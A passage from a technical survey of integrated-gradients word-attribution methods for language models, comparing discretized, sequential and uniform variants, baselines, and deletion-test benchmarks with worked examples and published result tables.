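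The invented classifier shows only that this can go completely wrong. A trained network may behave reasonably between the baseline and the text, and the high scores for "and" in LLaMA only hint that it sometimes doesn't. Deleting "and" and "Columbia" one at a time from the original sentence would have been a direct test. One could also choose a route that stays closer to real words, but completeness holds on every route, so a correct total is no reason to trust one route over another.

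## Paths that stay closer to real words, and how they score

Researchers have tried two ways to keep the path from the baseline to the text away from vectors unlike any in training. One bends each word's path so that it passes near other words, and the other moves a single word while leaving the rest of the text intact. Both scored better than integrated gradients in the papers that introduced them, but much of the improvement depends on the choice of baseline token.

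### Bending the path towards words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a chain of points near words in the vocabulary. If p⁽ᵏ⁾ is the whole text at step k, the score for coordinate j of token i is

DIGᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(p⁽ᵏ⁾) × (pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾).

The method multiplies each step's gradient by the distance the coordinate moves in that step and adds the results. If the points are evenly spaced on a straight line, this is the usual sum for integrated gradients (IG).

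The algorithm builds each token's chain backwards, from its embedding w to the baseline b, in m steps:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of w in the vocabulary. For DistilBERT on the SST2 film reviews, Sanyal and Ren used 500 neighbours and 30 steps.
2. Adjust each neighbour. Keep every coordinate that lies between wⱼ and bⱼ, and replace every other coordinate with wⱼ − (wⱼ − bⱼ)/m.
3. Choose one neighbour as the anchor. The Greedy rule picks the neighbour that the adjustment moves least. The MaxCount rule picks the one with the most coordinates that needed no adjustment.
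4. Use the adjusted anchor as the next point on the path, then repeat the search from the anchor itself.

In an invented example with two coordinates, the word "good" is at (4, 4), the baseline is at (0, 0) and m = 4, so any coordinate that needs replacing becomes 3.

| Neighbour | Embedding | After adjustment | Distance moved | Coordinates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | (4.5, 4.5) | (3, 3) | 2.12 | 0 |
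| "fine" | (1, 6) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |

Greedy chooses "great" and MaxCount chooses "fine". Greedy's next point, (3, 3), is on the straight line because the replacement values are the coordinates of the line's first step. Discretized IG therefore mixes coordinates from real words with coordinates from the straight line, and its points are near words but rarely at them.

Sanyal and Ren measure how far a path still is from real words with the word-approximation error, the average distance from each point on the path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. The error would be zero if every point were a word's embedding.

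They adjust the anchors so that every coordinate moves from baseline to word without turning back, which they considered necessary for the sum to approximate the integral. Enguehard points out that the sum also approximates the integral on paths that turn back. The restriction is still useful because it rules out detours like the one around the unit square, which gave a negative score to an input that never lowers the output.

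A path made entirely of words would solve only part of the problem. All the tokens move at once, each along its own chain, so the intermediate texts are strings of unrelated near-words. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same objection for models that read genetic data, where discretized IG gives each position a valid value but nobody has observed the resulting combination.

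### Three deletion scores

The papers on these methods judge word scores with three deletion tests. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the original text. The tests use the highest-scored 20% of words:

| Measure | Average over texts of | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | log [p(top words replaced by a filler token) / p(x)] | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | p(x) − p(top words removed) | Higher |
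| Sufficiency | p(x) − p(only the top words kept) | Lower |

Despite its name, the log-odds score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A score of −0.950 means that replacing the top words reduced the probability to e^(−0.950), or 39%, of its original value, taking the geometric mean over texts. (The formula for comprehensiveness in Sanyal and Ren's appendix has the opposite sign, but their results follow the convention in the table.)

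With padding as both the baseline and the filler token, they got these results for DistilBERT on SST2:

| Method | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Word-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.344 |
| Discretized IG, Greedy | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| Discretized IG, MaxCount | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 | 0.227 |

MaxCount's top words reduced the probability to 28% of its original value, and its path was about a third closer to real words.

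Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of film reviews. Each cell below gives the log-odds for IG, Greedy and MaxCount, in that order.

| Model | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.950, −1.222, −1.259 | −0.446, −0.878, −0.795 | −0.424, −0.501, −0.467 |
| RoBERTa | −0.738, −0.756, −0.826 | −0.733, −0.683, −0.470 | −0.368, −0.393, −0.361 |
| BERT | −0.670, −0.879, −0.777 | −0.641, −1.152, −0.995 | −0.789, −1.056, −0.874 |

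At least one discretized version beat IG in eight of the nine settings. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG did better on all three deletion scores. The gains on RoBERTa's other two datasets were small, and on Rotten Tomatoes IG had slightly better comprehensiveness, 0.149 against 0.148 for Greedy.

Sanyal and Ren's tables don't quite support their statement that their method beat all its rivals in eight settings on every measure. On BERT, plain gradient times input had better sufficiency than both discretized versions, Greedy and MaxCount, on all three datasets. On IMDB, for example, it scored 0.231, while Greedy scored 0.240 and MaxCount 0.245 (lower is better).

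### Does being near words explain the gain?

The argument for discretized IG is that gradients are more reliable near real words. If so, methods with lower word-approximation error should also have better deletion scores. This held for DistilBERT on SST2, but for RoBERTa on IMDB, MaxCount reduced the error from 0.708 to 0.470 and worsened the log-odds from −0.733 to −0.470. Across the nine settings, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 1.00 to −0.68 and averaged 0.32. Each correlation comes from only three methods, which is too few to make any single one reliable.

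Sanyal and Ren also ran a more informative experiment, in which they chose each anchor at random from DistilBERT's whole vocabulary and then adjusted it as usual. On IMDB, this gave log-odds of −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for their best version, so random words produced about 90% of the best version's gain over IG. On Rotten Tomatoes they produced about 65%. Choosing at random among near neighbours did slightly better than choosing from the whole vocabulary on IMDB, but slightly worse on Rotten Tomatoes.

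So the anchor's similarity to the original word matters much less than the design suggests. Leaving the straight line may help by itself, or the adjustment may help regardless of the anchor. Sanyal and Ren didn't test the adjustment without real words, for example by applying it to random vectors, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### More steps, larger errors

With a fixed path, adding steps reduces the gap between the total of the scores and F(x) − F(b). For discretized IG, adding steps also changes the path, because the chain visits more words. These are the errors for DistilBERT on SST2, as percentages:

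| Steps | IG | Discretized IG, MaxCount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 11.0 |

To reduce the error, Sanyal and Ren keep the chain of words and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181. A more accurate integral along the same path gave slightly worse deletion scores, which is a reason to doubt that the path integral itself produces the advantage.

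The search for anchors also takes time. The software can search for all the words in a text in parallel, but it has to build each chain one step at a time because each point depends on the one before it.

Sanyal and Ren also asked people to rank the highlights that IG, discretized IG and GradientSHAP produced for the same sentences. GradientSHAP is a faster relative of IG that samples random points between the text and the baseline. They used 50 sentences from each of two datasets and showed the model's prediction with each one. Discretized IG had a significantly better average rank than IG on both datasets. The rankings measure how well the highlights seemed to justify the prediction, which people can judge without knowing what the model relied on. Sanyal and Ren also display ten example sentences and consider IG's highlights more plausible for three of them, but they recommend against judging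 methods by such examples alone.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential IG, from 2023, deals with the strings of unrelated near-words by leaving the rest of the text alone. To score word i, it replaces that word with the mask token and moves its vector in a straight line back to the original embedding. Every other word keeps its full embedding throughout. If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text with word i masked, and b is the mask token's embedding, then

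SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + t(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)) dt.

The method repeats this for every word. It then adds up each word's coordinate scores and divides all the sums by a common norm.

This resembles BERT's training, which uses mostly intact sentences with a few masks. But the vectors between the mask and the word are still unlike any token, so the method only reduces the number of strange vectors to one.

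### The same score from two forward passes

The sum of a word's coordinate scores doesn't depend on those in-between vectors. Let h(t) be the output when word i has moved a fraction t of the way from the mask to its embedding. Nothing else in the text changes, so the chain rule gives

h′(t) = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bⱼ) ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + t(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)).

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾).

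The word's score before normalisation is therefore the output for the text minus the output with that word masked. Two forward passes give exactly this number, without gradients. Enguehard states this equation as a form of completeness for each word, but doesn't conclude that the integral is unnecessary for word scores. Normalisation doesn't affect this conclusion, since it divides every word's score in a text by the same positive number and so leaves their order unchanged.

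Masking needs n + 1 forward passes for a text of n words, because all the words share the pass for the original text. Sequential IG with 50 steps needs 50n forward passes and as many backward passes. For a 25-word sentence, masking needs 26 forward passes, while Sequential IG needs 1,250 passes in each direction. Enguehard reports that scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews with Sequential IG took about five days for BERT. Compared with Sequential IG at 50 steps, masking would need about a fiftieth as many forward passes, which suggests it would take under two and a half hours, even without counting the backward passes it avoids.

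Compared with masking a word directly, computing its score with the integral adds only numerical error. With BERT on SST2, cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 worsened the log-odds from −1.19 to −1.14, which direct masking would avoid. The integral also gives a score for each coordinate of the embedding, showing how the effect of masking is divided among them. Someone studying particular coordinates might want these scores, but Sequential IG sums them before reporting a word's score.

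The identity also shows that Sequential IG gives equal scores to two identical words that play identical roles, contrary to what Enguehard argues in an appendix. Suppose F(u, v) = F(v, u) for any two words, and the text contains the same word u twice. The scores are F(u, u) − F(mask, u) and F(u, u) − F(u, mask), which are equal. Symmetry can still fail for single coordinates of different words.

Enguehard's library, tint, can report a convergence error, but this can be misleading for Sequential IG. It compares the sum of all the scores with F(x) − F(b) for a baseline that replaces the whole text. Sequential IG's scores don't generally add up to that difference, so the error can stay large at any number of steps. On BERT and SST2, it was 4.82 with 50 steps and 4.93 with 10, while IG's was 0.304 with 50. A correct check would compare each word's sum with F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾), but that difference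 is already the word's score, so computing it would make the integration unnecessary.

### What masking one word misses

Masking one word at a time brings back the saturation problem whenever words can substitute for each other. If the text in the "great film" example were "great great", both words would score zero with a zero baseline, because either one alone brings the output to its maximum.

This can also lead to the wrong choice of words in a deletion test. Let a, s and u be the strengths of "great", "superb" and "fun", each 0 when masked and 1 when present, and let

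F = 0.8 × min(1, a + s) + 0.2u.

| Method | "great" | "superb" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential IG | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| IG | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a test masks one word, Sequential IG ranks the best single word to mask, "fun", highest, and masking it lowers the output by 0.2. If the test masks two, masking IG's top words, "great" and "superb", lowers the output by 0.8, while masking Sequential IG's top words, "fun" and one of the others, lowers it by only 0.2. He et al. saw a similar pattern when they compared erasure with IG on translation models.

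### The baseline mattered more than the path

Enguehard compared Sequential IG with IG and the Greedy version of discretized IG on the same models and datasets that Sanyal and Ren had used, first with a mask baseline and then with padding. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SST2:

| Model | Baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
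| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

On DistilBERT with a padding baseline, bending the path raised comprehensiveness by 0.06. Keeping the path straight and changing the baseline to the mask raised it by 0.19. With the mask, IG had better comprehensiveness and log-odds than discretized IG in all nine settings. Discretized IG's advantage with padding therefore seems to have come from partly compensating for a poor baseline.

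Sequential IG still led in most settings with the mask baseline, but by much less than with padding. It scored worse than IG on log-odds and comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes (−0.533 against −0.540, and 0.331 against 0.341), on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB (0.404 against 0.441), and on sufficiency for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (0.251 against 0.242).

By the masking identity, these results are also approximately what masking each word would give, which Enguehard's comparison doesn't list separately. Much of the improvement over gradient methods in that comparison therefore comes from a technique that needs no gradients.

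An independent test found little benefit from Sequential IG. Aghababaei and colleagues ran it on BERTAgent, their RoBERTa-based model of agency, using a zero vector as the baseline. Sequential IG beat IG only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for IG. The advantage may be limited to short texts because removing a fifth of a ten-token text removes just two tokens, so the effects of single words predict the result well. In longer texts, the test removes more words at once, and their combined effect matters more. That doesn't explain why Sequential IG did well on long IMDB reviews in Enguehard's tests, where the baseline, the task and the models were all different.

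### When the test uses the baseline's own token

Deletion tests can favour a method whose baseline resembles the token that replaces the deleted words. For Sequential IG, this follows from the identity that its score for a word equals the drop in output when the mask replaces that word. If a test masks one word and measures the same output, no method can choose a word that lowers the output more. When a test masks several words, interactions can remove this advantage, as in the example with "fun", but the scores still measure the effect of masking each word alone, which is closely related to what the test measures.

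A linear model shows the effect for ordinary IG. Let F = x₁ + 3x₂, with one coordinate per word, and set x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2.

| Replacement value | Drop from replacing word 1 | Drop from replacing word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |

In a linear model, the drop is exactly the word's IG score from a baseline equal to the replacement value. IG with a baseline of 0 therefore selects the best word when the test replaces words with 0, and the wrong word when the test replaces them with 1. The results reverse with a baseline of 1, though neither baseline gives a more faithful account of the model.

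*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models. If the test replaces inputs with zero, the best methods include gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline. If the test adds random noise to the inputs, the best methods are the plain gradient and its smoothed version, because the size of the original input no longer matters. The paper also compares more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and finds that their ranking depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

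Enguehard's log-odds scores appear to have this problem. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its results should be the same in the mask and padding experiments. For BERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the same to within rounding, but its log-odds were −0.263 in the mask experiment and −0.454 in the padding experiment. The token used to replace the top words probably changed together with the baseline. If so, the log-odds from the two experiments can't be compared, and each set favours methods with a matching baseline.

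Comprehensiveness doesn't seem to have changed in this way, and it also shows a large gain for IG with the mask, so the matching tokens can't explain the whole improvement. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. It would also help to repeat each test with a replacement that no method used as a baseline.

### Spacing the points evenly

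Sinha Roy and Kundu returned to bent paths in 2024 with Uniform Discretized IG. They objected that Sanyal and Ren's chains can wander, because each anchor is a neighbour of the one before it and nothing keeps the chain near the line to the baseline. The points can also bunch together, leaving a long jump elsewhere. Their algorithm fixes the spacing first:

1. Place K evenly spaced points on the straight line, with point k at b + (k/K)(w − b).
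2. Find the nearest words to each point, and choose an anchor among them by the Greedy or MaxCount rule.
3. Adjust the anchor's coordinates as in discretized IG, so that they lie between the word and the baseline.
4. Multiply each gradient by the distance to the next adjusted point, and add up the products.

The formula is the same as for discretized IG but uses different points p⁽ᵏ⁾. Each search now starts from the line, so one unusual anchor can't pull the rest of the path away from it.

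Sinha Roy and Kundu also changed the baseline from padding to the mask, while discretized IG kept its padding baseline. The results they report for IG on SST2 match Sanyal and Ren's padding results in all six published figures. The new method therefore differed from the methods it was compared with in both path and baseline, and Enguehard had already found that the baseline matters a lot. The table compares comprehensiveness for the new method and for IG from each baseline, taking IG's mask results from Enguehard.

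| Model and dataset | IG, padding | Uniform Discretized IG, mask | IG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

Plain IG with the mask baseline did best in every row. The last column comes from separate experiments that used a different sample of IMDB reviews, so the comparison is rough. It is most reliable on SST2, where the two papers' padding results for IG nearly agree. A direct test would run both paths from the mask baseline on the same texts, and would probably show that the even spacing contributed little or nothing to the gain over IG.

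The new method was slightly worse on sufficiency than even IG with padding for both models on Rotten Tomatoes. On a question-answering task, its lead was small. With the top half of the tokens removed, its comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for discretized IG.

The even spacing improved the totals. With it, the median completeness error ranged from 15% to 31% across models and datasets, compared with 30% to 110% for discretized IG. But Sanyal and Ren aimed for an average of no more than 5%, and the lowest of these medians is three times that. Sinha Roy and Kundu's 33% for discretized IG on DistilBERT and SST2 is also far above the 4.9% that Sanyal and Ren found. A different number of neighbours might account for some of the gap, since Sanyal and Ren's error rose to 21% when they searched 10 neighbours instead of 500.

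With 30 steps each, discretized IG took twice as long as IG, and Uniform Discretized IG took six times as long. Sinha Roy and Kundu also compared the methods at equal running time, using BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. Uniform Discretized IG with 10 steps had log-odds of −1.128, while IG with 60 steps had −0.936. The extra running time is therefore manageable, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. Uniform Discretized IG also did better with 10 steps than with 30 (−1.073), so here too a finer path didn't improve deletion scores.

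## Deletion tests on generative language models

The deletion tests of Sequential IG and competing methods used film-review classifiers built on models with a trained mask token. A generative model makes a new prediction for every token it generates, so each generated token can have its own set of word scores. Researchers have to choose which output value to explain at each step, and they usually have no trained mask token to use as a baseline or to replace deleted words.

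### A new attribution for each generated token

Suppose a model answers a 200-token prompt with 50 tokens. The scores for the 30th generated token cover the 200 prompt tokens and the 29 tokens already written. Explaining all 50 tokens gives 11,225 scores.

Scores for one generated token can miss influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might write "Texas" and then "Austin". The scores for "Austin" could be high for "Texas" and low for "Dallas", even though "Dallas" led the model to write "Texas". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds this indirect influence to the scores from five attribution methods, including IG. On Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, this improved the results of perturbation tests in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

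The simplest output to explain is the logit of one token. Explaining the difference between two logits shows why the model ranked one word above another, and Singh and Chaudhary used such a difference to compare "Evaluation" with "Deployment". For longer answers, Wang and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores its deletion tests by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower for being long. But an important change in one token may barely affect the mean. If one token's probability in a 100-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01 and the others stay the same, the geometric mean falls by only about 4%.

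Madsen and colleagues point out that masked diffusion models, unlike most generative language models, have a trained mask token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a fully masked prompt as the baseline for these models and computes a new attribution at each step of generation. The signed token scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt.

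### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Liu and colleagues ran deletion tests on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only if they read the whole passage. In the translation dataset, the model receives a German text and most of its English translation, then predicts the translation's final token.

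They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the correct token's log-probability. If Δ₅, Δ₁₀ and Δ₂₀ are the three changes, the area-over-the-curve score is

½ × 0.05 × (Δ₅ + Δ₁₀) + ½ × 0.10 × (Δ₁₀ + Δ₂₀).

More negative scores are better, because deleting important tokens should make the correct token less likely. The 10% deletion counts for half of the total weight. Changes of −4, −6 and −10, for example, give a score of −1.05. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as averages, but an average would require dividing by 0.15, which gives −7 here. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between methods, but converting the scores into probabilities is unsafe because of it.

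They compared IG and gradient times input with three scores of their own, each the gradient norm of a different output. Let y be the vector from which the model computes its logits, so that the logit of word v is wᵥ · y.

| Score | Output | What the output represents |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | w · y for the correct token | That token's logit |
| Fisher | u · y, with u held fixed | Movement in the direction that changes the predicted probabilities most |
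| Temperature | Length of y | How strongly the model favours its likeliest tokens |

The Fisher score measures changes in the probabilities by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a small step δ in y, the divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

Here the rows of W are the vectors wᵥ, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and u is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. If only two next words were possible, u would point along the difference between their vectors, so the Fisher score would rank tokens by the gradient norm of the difference between the two logits.

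For the Temperature score, lengthening y multiplies every logit by the same factor and makes the distribution more peaked. However, a normalisation layer has just set the length of y, so that length can vary only through the layer's learned weights.

The table gives the score on LAMBADA, then the score on translation.

| Model | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
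|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26, −0.30 | −1.19, −1.04 | −1.28, −1.04 | −1.30, −1.06 | −1.32, −1.09 | −1.32, −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23, −0.19 | −0.69, −0.61 | −1.12, −0.77 | −1.16, −0.78 | −1.17, −0.76 | −1.17, −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35, −0.25 | −1.71, −1.36 | −1.72, −1.35 | −1.68, −1.24 | −1.86, −1.38 | −1.77, −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29, −0.20 | −1.39, −1.12 | −1.39, −1.11 | −1.34, −1.01 | −1.55, −1.20 | −1.41, −1.15 |
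| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42, −0.41 | −0.69, −0.87 | −1.56, −1.36 | −1.64, −1.30 | −1.66, −1.29 | −1.67, −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29, −0.18 | −1.50, −1.34 | −1.70, −1.17 | −1.78, −1.06 | −1.78, −0.99 | −1.81, −1.20 |

IG scored best only on Gemma-3 4B translation, at −1.34. On LLaMA-3.2 3B with LAMBADA, it scored −0.69, far behind gradient times input (−1.12) and the Fisher score (−1.17). IG used only 20 steps, and its gradients near the zero vector were distorted on LLaMA. These problems may have offset any advantage from using a zero baseline in a test that also replaces tokens with zeros.

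The Fisher score beat gradient times input in all 12 settings, but only by 0.02 to 0.11. Liu and colleagues report that their scores did significantly better than existing methods in 10 settings. For each setting, they picked the best of their three scores and the best existing method, then tested the difference on the same passages they had used to pick them. This favours the group with more methods to choose from.

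They were surprised that the Fisher and Temperature scores did so well without using the correct token. They suggest that the tokens that affect the whole distribution are also the ones the model's likely predictions depend on most. The Fisher score may have done well for a simpler reason. The test measures a log-probability, but IG, gradient times input and the Semantic score all explained a logit, so they also count changes that raise every logit equally, which don't affect the log-probability. The Fisher score ignores such changes. Testing the gradient norm of the correct token's log-probability would show how much of the Fisher score's advantage comes from this mismatch.

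The benchmark also doesn't test the usual word scores for IG and gradient times input, because Liu and colleagues used L2 norms instead of signed sums. A token that makes the correct answer much less likely can have a large norm, and deleting it makes the answer more likely, which worsens the deletion score. A signed sum would put that token at the bottom of the ranking. Without results for signed sums, the poor scores on LLaMA can't be attributed to IG alone.

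### Padding instead of zeros

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token's embedding in place of the zero vector, leaving the attention mask unchanged. Each method still deleted the same tokens, so any change in the results comes from the replacement. The table gives the score with zeros, then with padding.

| Model and dataset | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Temperature | Fisher |
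|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23, −0.34 | −0.69, −0.77 | −1.12, −1.32 | −1.17, −1.35 | −1.17, −1.37 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42, −0.63 | −0.69, −0.81 | −1.56, −0.80 | −1.66, −0.81 | −1.67, −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41, −0.85 | −0.87, −1.02 | −1.36, −1.03 | −1.29, −1.04 | −1.39, −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29, −0.25 | −1.50, −0.51 | −1.70, −0.51 | −1.78, −0.54 | −1.81, −0.52 |
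| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18, −0.14 | −1.34, −0.42 | −1.17, −0.43 | −0.99, −0.48 | −1.20, −0.46 |

On Gemma-3 4B translation, IG's lead disappears, and the Temperature score goes from the worst of the gradient methods to the best. On Gemma-3 1B, gradient times input loses its large lead over IG. Random deletion on this model does about four-fifths as much damage as the best method, so the padding version of the test hardly distinguishes between methods.

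IG's poor result on LLaMA-3.2 3B is more robust, since it trails the other methods by a wide margin with both replacements. The order of the methods on Qwen also hardly changed. Liu and colleagues say they avoided end-of-text tokens as replacements because these can attract attention regardless of content, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token.

### A steering study that favoured IG

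Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about IG in *GRAINS*. They used word scores to steer a model, changing its behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activations. Their target was the log-probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one, such as a truthful and a false answer to the same question.

The method works in four steps:

1. Compute IG with five steps and sum each token's coordinate scores, keeping the sign.
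2. Replace the three tokens that most favour the good answer with the baseline and record how the activations change in each layer. Do the same for the three that most favour the bad answer.
3. Find the main direction of each change across 50 examples, and subtract the second direction from the first to get one steering vector per layer.
4. Add these vectors to the activations while the model answers new questions, then rescale the activations to their original length.

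They compared ways of choosing the tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Token choice | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Toxigen (toxicity) | FaithEval (faithfulness to context) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
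| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |

IG had the best average, though SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. Random tokens produced more than a quarter of IG's average gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on attribution. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test gradient times input. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the plain gradient, because the method needs signed scores. If they summed the gradient's coordinates as they did for IG, the sums rank tokens in the same order as the mean of the derivatives, which did badly on planted rules.

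Accuracy after steering shows whether the chosen tokens help to build a useful vector, but it is only indirect evidence that the original answer depended on them. A deletion test in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Removing the tokens with the most negative IG scores made the model favour the good answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores made it favour that answer less. This supports the signs of the scores, which Liu and colleagues discard by taking norms, but the test didn't include other attribution methods.

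*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used gradients to measure how reasoning steps influence one another, then looked for a small set of steps that was enough for the task. The sets were slightly smaller with IG than with the plain gradient or gradient times input. The researchers kept the plain gradient because the gain was small and IG took much more computation.

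### The objection that deletion makes unnatural text

A model that predicts the next token learns from complete texts, so deleting or blanking words gives it input unlike its training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) argue in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that deletion tests may therefore measure how well a model handles unfamiliar text rather than whether the deleted words were important.

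They measured how unlikely the altered texts were under two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow general instructions. They counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original texts. The table shows the percentage of unnatural texts on SST-2, with the range across three attribution methods.

| Change to the highest-scored tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
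|---|---|---|
| Erase them | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Replace them with an unknown-word marker | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Replace them with a mask marker | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Hide them with the attention mask | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Have another model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures in the middle column to mean that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text, so the measure may not work after fine-tuning. Their better evidence is that different replacements ranked the attribution methods similarly on the fine-tuned model. On the instruction-following model, only the rewriting models produced closely matching rankings.

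One remedy is to use a second language model as an editor, trained to fill in blanks so that a text fits a given label. The test blanks the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills them in to suit the original model's second-choice label. If the original model's answer doesn't change, the test blanks another 10%, up to 50%. An attribution method does better if the editor needs fewer blanks to change the answer.

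| Word score | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-following | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| IG | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

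These are the average percentages of tokens blanked, measured with the smallest of the three main editors. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used signed word scores for IG and gradient times input, and IG was still close to random. They ran IG with only five steps from a zero baseline, which may have been too few.

The way scores were combined could also explain why IG and KernelSHAP did about as badly as random on the fine-tuned model. To explain why the model preferred its first-choice label to its second, the second label's scores were subtracted from the first's. For IG and KernelSHAP, each label's scores were divided by their Euclidean length before subtracting, while the other methods in the table subtracted directly. Dividing first can change how words rank. Suppose two words score (3, 4) for the first label and (0, 0.5) for the second. Subtracting directly gives (3,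 3.5), so the second word ranks higher. Dividing first gives (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2), so it ranks lower.

The editor may change the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the model, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. A strong editor could also reverse a review's meaning by editing any of many positions, which would make the choice of tokens matter less. Their tests covered only classification, where there is an obvious alternative label, and not open-ended answers, which have none.

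### Replies from 2026

Comparing the top tokens with an equal number of random tokens partly answers the objection, because random deletions also make the text unnatural. In Liu and colleagues' test with zeros, the Fisher score on LLaMA-3.2 3B and LAMBADA was five times as large as the random score, so unnatural text alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is less useful for choosing between two attribution methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths, since one may simply pick tokens whose removal disrupts the text more.

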